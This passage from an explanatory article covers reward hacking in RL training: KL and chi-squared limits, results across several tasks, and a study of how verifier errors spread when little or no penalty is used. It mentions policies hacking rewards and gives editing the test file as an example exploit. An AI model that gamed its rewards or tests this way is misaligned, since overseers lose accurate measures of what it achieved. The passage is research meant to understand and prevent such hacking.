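| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Helpful answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

Both limits prevented the collapse that unlimited training caused. In traffic and insulin dosing, the chi-squared limit also achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, and the best of the other limits tested achieved 21%. These results overstate how well all the limits work, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each one. In the task of giving helpful answers, the gap between the two limits was smaller than the variation between seeds. The researchers didn't train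 on the true reward for that task because they found that a policy could hack it too.

A limit also depends on having a good policy to stay close to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give this as a reason to repair the reward instead, since their method can learn from a poor reference policy without keeping the new policy near it. Language-model developers usually have a reasonable starting policy. They can also limit how far the policy drifts by returning to that starting policy between rounds of retraining, as in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

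### Checkable tasks with little or no limit

Much current training uses tasks where a program checks the answer, such as mathematics and coding. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, November 2026) says that developers often run this training with a small KL term or none, though it cites no survey of how common that is. The paper examines what happens to a verifier's errors under such training.

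Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to every correct answer and a few wrong ones, and 0 to the rest. The reweighting formula multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\lambda}$, before normalisation. At the optimum, accepted answers would therefore be more common, but the share of them that are wrong would be the same as in the starting policy, whatever the strength of the penalty.

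Real training can depart from this because one network answers every prompt. When the reward model accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, the update also makes that answer more likely on other prompts. When it rejects the answer on a prompt, the answer scores below average there, and the update makes it less likely everywhere. Roughly, the wrong answer spreads if the reward model accepts a larger share of its occurrences than the policy's current pass rate. As the pass rate rises during training, an exploit that spread early may become less common.

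The researchers tested this on 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers, using a network of 101,706 parameters. The setup was small enough that they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. The verifier accepted one wrong answer per problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's error rate constant. In the starting policy, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong.

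| Training method | Different wrong answer for each problem | Same wrong answer for all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, selected learning rate | Fell by 10 points | Rose by 3 points (standard error 5) |
| Adam, three times that rate | Fell by 10 points | Rose by 60 points |
| GRPO, with sampled answers | Fell by 10 points | Rose by 66 points |

In the first row, the change for the shared wrong answer could easily be zero, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the end ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs. At even higher learning rates, the unshared errors spread too. Shared errors spread more than unshared ones at every rate where training converged. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, this difference disappeared, and accuracy with the shared wrong answer stayed at 95.9%.

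A KL penalty did not clearly help. When each problem had a different wrong answer, training without the penalty nearly eliminated these errors. With a penalty of 0.3, their share ended at its starting level, and accuracy was 82.1% instead of 97.8%. The penalty kept the policy close to the starting policy's mix of right and wrong answers.

The results also suggest first fixing verifier errors that are shared across problems. The researchers compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that differed from problem to problem. Removing the shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for the other repair. At the higher learning rate, the gap widened to 38 points. The verifier's score would not have revealed the difference, because it was at least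 0.97 in every case.

The network was tiny, and the researchers planted the errors in its initial training instead of letting them emerge on their own. In a large model, a shared exploit is more likely to be a general behaviour, such as editing the test file, than an identical string. Li and colleagues suggest measuring how much wrong answers reinforce one another across prompts in real language models, which would show whether the pattern holds there.
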